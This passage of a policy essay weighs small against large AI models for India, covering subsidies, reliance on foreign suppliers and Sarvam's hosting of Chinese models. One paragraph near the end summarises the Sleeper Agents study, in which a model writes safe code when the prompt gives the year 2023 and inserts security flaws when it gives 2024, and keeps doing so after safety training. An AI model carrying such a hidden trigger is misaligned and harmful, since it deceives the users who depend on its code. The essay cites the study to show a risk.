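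The white paper's advice to try a simple rule or form before a model would help here. A form could contain the outdated age too, but an official could find it in a single line and correct it for everyone. If the department still wants a chatbot, it should let only officers refuse a pension. When the chatbot tells the woman she doesn't seem to qualify, it should give the rule, the date of its source and an officer's phone number. It should also tell her, in her own language, that she can apply anyway. Those sentences would cost almost nothing to generate, but the department would have to pay for enough officers to answer the phone.

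## Does India still need large models?

The finance ministry's economists recommended favouring small models in January 2026, before the white paper did. Yet most of the government's computing subsidy goes to organisations that build foundation models, and officials now support one with a trillion parameters.

Most of the dispute is about whether India should train large models. India can use them without training any, so someone who thinks Indian agencies need them may still want to leave the training to others.

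### Official advice and official money

The Economic Survey is the finance ministry's non-binding yearly review of the economy. In its *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the ministry's economists call the pursuit of scale for its own sake "neither efficient nor necessary". They think India would struggle to catch up at the frontier because of "prohibitive fiscal costs" and foreign export restrictions on the most advanced chips. They would rather spend on systems for particular sectors. The Week's *Economic Survey 2025–26* (2026) gives some of their examples, such as identifying crop diseases and helping doctors screen X-rays in district hospitals.

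The same chapter proposes a shared public platform much like the one Ravindran and Narayanan wanted in 2025. Vision IAS, an exam-coaching company, calls it AI-OS in its summary, *Chapter 14* (2026), and compares it to Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface. The state would provide shared computing, pooled datasets and a public library of code. Small models would run on phones and personal computers, which would leave India less exposed to a worldwide shortage of GPUs.

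The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India has published two white papers on the subject. According to DSCI, an Indian data-security body, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (December 2025) treated access as a matter of fair opportunity for villages, small institutions and startups. Independent Directors Databank (2026) quotes the paper's aim of making computing and data available "beyond a limited set of large firms and major urban hubs".

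In their 2026 paper on Indian foundation models, Jain and Thakur recommend both large and small models. Large models would form a base layer, and developers would build small ones on top for farming, health and other sectors. With foreign models, they worry most that a bias in one foundation model can carry over into every application built on it. An Indian model could have the same problem, but Indian developers could correct it at the source. Jain and Thakur say the papers are not formal policy.

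The IndiaAI Mission funds both sizes too. It invited proposals in January 2025, received 506 by April, and chose 20. Twelve are for large models and eight for small ones, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The computing subsidy is much more concentrated: builders of foundation models received ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion committed, or 83%, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%. These figures come from ThePrint's analysis of approvals up to 8 October 2026, cited by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan. Some of the builders' share pays for small models, but the split still falls far short of the December paper's aim of wide access.

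IIT Madras therefore added little to the government's stated preference for small models. Its advice for individual offices is more original. It recommends that an office declare a requirement, try a form or a rule before using AI, and cap the total resources a programme may use.

### The argument for small models first

Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, briefly made the argument in October 2026. In Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026), he describes three stages: using existing applications, adapting open models to local conditions, and developing frontier models from scratch. He wants India to focus on getting millions of firms and workers to use AI, and on expanding health and education projects that now reach only some states. He says India should invest in frontier AI only where it has a comparative advantage, because it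 has "competing development needs".

The Bank estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Compounded over ten years, that would make workers about 1% to 8% more productive. Where India falls in this range depends partly on how fast it deploys AI, which is a reason to spend on adoption. But the estimate has little to do with model size. A small application can run on a large model, and Belinga's first stage could well include paying for foreign frontier models.

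Some investors go further. In ANI's *India's AI Strategy* (2026), Will Poole of Capria Ventures advises India not to "chase foundation models" but to build specialised products it can export. Venture capitalists who fund such products would benefit if India followed that advice.

The full argument has four premises: most public tasks are narrow, small models do them well enough, money for frontier training would do more good elsewhere, and India can buy whatever it still lacks.

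### Narrow tasks and the exceptions

The first premise is probably true if we count tasks, since most of what a public office might want from AI is transcribing a call, translating a letter or finding the right rule. But in a count, defending a hospital network against a cyberattack has the same weight as transcribing one phone call. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Sarvam says small models cannot serve coding, cybersecurity, work on biological molecules or additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and lists these as uses for its planned trillion-parameter model.

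Cyber defence is the strongest of these examples because the performance it needs depends on what attackers can do. A crop helpline needs roughly the same accuracy from year to year, but a defender needs to find flaws before attackers do, and attackers can use the best model they can get. In the August 2025 final of an AI contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, competing systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The teams combined older tools with commercial language models. Following the white paper's own rule of choosing the cheapest design that meets the requirement could therefore mean choosing a frontier model for this job.

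AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, are another exception. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes only 8%. A small model may still be usable if officials divide the work into short stages and have someone check each one, but the checking takes away much of the labour saving.

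The second premise holds better for some narrow tasks than for others. Small models do well at transcription and sentence translation in the major Indian languages, but much less well at facts and advice. An unnamed official was more optimistic in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), saying that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not say how capacity was measured, and the figure could describe a large gap. If a frontier model scores 95% on a test, a model with 80% of that score gets 76% and makes almost five times as many mistakes.

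Defenders of small models can reply that the exceptions involve relatively few people. A few thousand security engineers and scientists might need a very capable model, while hundreds of millions of people use helplines that don't need one. On this view, India needs access to large models for certain work, but that doesn't mean it has to train them.

### What else the money could buy

Cost is a strong argument against trying to match the frontier but a weak one against training large models in general. At the subsidised price of an H100 in India, a run near frontier scale would cost about ₹38 billion by the earlier estimate, while training a model like Kimi K2 would cost roughly ₹190 million. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. It has a trillion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only 32 billion per token. Training it on 15.5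 trillion tokens, as Moonshot did, takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.1 million H100-hours.

That figure covers only the final training run. Experiments, failed runs, data and salaries could easily make the total several times higher, and a copy of a 2025 model would be well behind the best models by now. Even with these added costs, a trillion-parameter model doesn't have to be ruinously expensive.

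Whether the existing subsidy is enough depends on which of these goals the government has in mind. The Mission can afford several large models but not a frontier one. Approved users get a 40% discount, or about ₹61 an hour on an H100. If builders spent the whole ₹10.58 billion on H100s, it would cover the discount on about 170 million hours. That is enough for about eighty runs like Kimi K2's, but only about 40% of one run near frontier scale, and the government has divided the subsidy among many builders.

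Spending the ₹10.58 billion on something else would do modest good. It comes to ₹7 for each person in India, or enough to pay 1.8 million farmers their ₹6,000 under PM-KISAN for one year.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, makes a better case for spending the money on data instead. He asks whether each thing the Mission pays for would happen without public money. He argues that computing gets cheaper anyway, but that no one will collect recordings and text in India's smaller languages unless the government pays for it. He is probably right about the languages, but his point about computing is weaker, since the price of renting an H100 rose by 22% in a single month this autumn.

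Sahdev's test also counts against subsidising some small models. Jain and Thakur list several that Indian companies have built outside the publicly coordinated programmes, including Zoho's models for business software, which have 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Companies will probably keep building small models for paying customers in Hindi and English. They have much less reason to build a pension assistant in Santali, so public money would make more difference there.

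The best reason to train at least a few large models is what people learn by doing it. Storyboard18's *India should prioritise AI applications, not large-scale frontier models, says Economic Survey* (2026) reports that the Survey acknowledges this benefit. According to Vision IAS, the Survey describes the expertise as knowledge that people rarely write down and acquire only by building large models. For example, engineers can learn how to rescue a failing training run, which they would not learn by buying finished models.

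Some of that knowledge carries over to frugal work. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training both models from scratch in India on the Mission's computing. The team also had to make them run efficiently on everything from top GPUs to laptops. But India can gain this knowledge without matching the most advanced models, and it loses much of the benefit if the engineers then move to California.

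Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that foundation models are a legitimate priority, but they think subsidising a few selected companies will not create an industry, because an industry needs many firms that can experiment and fail. Researchers and students receive 0.8% of the subsidy, so they get few chances to learn this way.

### Can India buy what it lacks?

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, thinks buying foreign models is itself the danger. In a speech in November 2026, he warned that India could become a "digital colony", "exporting data and importing intelligence" as it once exported cotton and imported cloth. He said foreign companies use Indian queries to improve their models, which then attract more Indian users. Sarvam sells an alternative to those models, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. The warning also applies more to free chatbots than to government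 contracts, because business customers can usually keep their data out of training.

India's bill for imported tokens could be substantial. Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports that Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other co-founder, says India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. Three trillion tokens a day, at an assumed average of $1 per million, would cost about $1.1 billion a year, which is about the same as the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. At $0.10 per million, the input price of the cheapest models, they would cost a tenth of that. Imports are not harmful in themselves, though, and India buys plenty of other technology abroad.

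The more serious problem is that a supplier, or its government, can stop selling. The American order restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that this risk is real. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised it in Washington the same month, saying "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in a technology meant for public services (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). The Americans told him that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". That assurance has some value, but the United States decides who counts as trusted and can change that decision.

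Small models do not remove this dependence. Bodhan AI's translation and speech models would keep working if Google and NVIDIA stopped publishing the models they are built on, but later versions would need a different base.

Open-weight models are the best answer to the fear of a cut-off. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost India ₹100 billion, an expected loss of ₹5 billion a year. If a downloaded open-weight model would prevent 80% of the damage, an Indian model could add at most ₹1 billion a year as insurance. This reason for India to train its own model weakens as open models improve. According to Vision IAS, the Survey's economists think open models are catching up with closed ones.

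A downloaded model grows out of date, its maker may keep the next version closed, and a large one needs imported GPUs to run. Its users also cannot fully inspect it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model could learn to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The possibility of such hidden behavior is a reason to keep downloaded models away from the most sensitive systems, even if no one has planted any in the models India uses.

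An interviewee in Shaastra also makes a cultural argument for Indian models, wanting AI that reflects "India's own philosophical traditions and social realities" and does more than translate someone else's. That is a good reason to collect Indian data and write Indian tests, but it doesn't settle how large a model should be, or whether developers should train it from scratch or adapt a foreign one.

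### Sarvam and the Chinese models

Sarvam tested many of these claims in November 2026 by launching Token Factory, a service that lets customers run several companies' models on GPUs in India. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, counted eight models on offer, including one of Sarvam's own and six Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Raghavan gave his "digital colony" speech in the same week.

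People online reacted angrily because the government had supported Sarvam as a builder of Indian models. Bordoloi largely defends the company but agreed with critics that public money was in effect subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. Kumar denied this, writing that Sarvam had used subsidised GPUs to train its own 105-billion-parameter model and served other companies' models on GPUs it had bought privately.

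Krishnan supported Sarvam on 25 November, saying the ministry saw no misuse. He based this partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry, not on an audit. Even if Kumar's account is entirely accurate, subsidised training leaves a company with more of its investors' money for everything else. The government may soon be one of those investors. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a planned stake, linked to the computing subsidy, that would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation.

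Sarvam's main defence was that it needs the income. Kumar said in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) that selling tokens helps pay for building models. The company reported serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, which would be about 15% of India's use if the country uses three trillion a day. This is good evidence that Indian customers want cheap general-purpose models and don't much mind where they come from.

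Raghavan's other defence was that customers' data stay in India. Krishnan made the same point about the government's use of open-weight models. Local hosting keeps data away from a foreign supplier, but it does not make them safe. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground markets now sell prompts and answers taken from companies that host models, for around $1,000 a terabyte. Some of this material exposes the internal addresses of banking systems. India has no mature security standard for such companies, and a careless host in India could leak as much as one abroad.

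The dispute was confusing partly because people used "sovereign" to mean several kinds of control. We can distinguish them by comparing three ways of getting an answer.

| Question | Foreign closed model | Chinese open-weight model on Indian servers | Sarvam-105B on Indian servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a foreign supplier switch off the current version? | Yes | No | No |
| Where does the data processing happen? | Usually abroad | India | India |
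| Do Indian developers know what went into training? | No | Only in part | Yes |
| Who makes the next version? | A foreign company | A foreign company, though Indians can adapt this one | An Indian company |
| Where do the GPUs come from? | Abroad | Abroad | Abroad |

Sarvam gives India control over daily operation, but not over development, when it moves customers from a closed foreign model to a Chinese one on its own servers. Sarvam's own model adds control over development. Neither changes the last row of the table. Reselling DeepSeek does not directly build Indian capability, as critics said, but it is more secure against a cut-off than renting a closed model, as defenders said.

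Another concern is how the models handle political topics. In January 2025, Indian users reported that DeepSeek's app refused to discuss Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. A company that hosts the model on its own can avoid the app's filters, but the model may still have biases from its training. This hardly matters for a coding assistant, but a school tutor or news service would need careful testing and perhaps a different model.

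### Positions in between

Few people in this debate want India to rely only on small models or to make everything itself. The Survey's economists prefer small models, but Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags Risks of India’s Reliance on Foreign AI Platforms* reports that they also warn against depending on overseas platforms. Ravindran and Narayanan's 2025 column allowed for Indian foundation models in critical areas.

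A roundtable in New Delhi, reported in IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026), reached a similar position in December. The participants treated sovereignty as a matter of degree and wanted India to decide, layer by layer, what to control and what it can safely buy. They thought smaller models might be enough for some uses. They also put more weight on practical powers, such as the right to audit a system and the ability to switch suppliers, than on a model's nationality. Officials can rehearse a switch, and if a helpline can move to its backup model over a weekend and still pass its tests, the threat of a cut-off is much weaker.

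The roundtable also heard that India has no official definition of AI sovereignty. An analysis of 55 central government documents found none. In March 2026 the IT ministry pointed departments with sensitive work to "sovereign cloud providers" without saying what makes a provider sovereign.

This vagueness already makes it unclear whether a government department may run DeepSeek on its own computers. In early November, Business Standard reported that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. Two weeks later, Krishnan said that the government was using open-weight models internally. The two policies would be compatible if the ban covered only closed models, or only defence and similar work.

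The people in the middle also disagree about what to fund. Belinga would invest where India has a comparative advantage, which suggests speech and Indian languages. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model is meant partly for coding and cybersecurity, where American and Chinese companies are far ahead. Funding it for those uses makes sense only if India needs a model it controls, even a worse one. That may be true for some military systems, but for most other users, a worse model is a poor defence against attackers with a better one. Before paying for a successor, the government could check whether Sarvam's model is worse by comparing how well it and the best open-weight model find flaws in India's public software.
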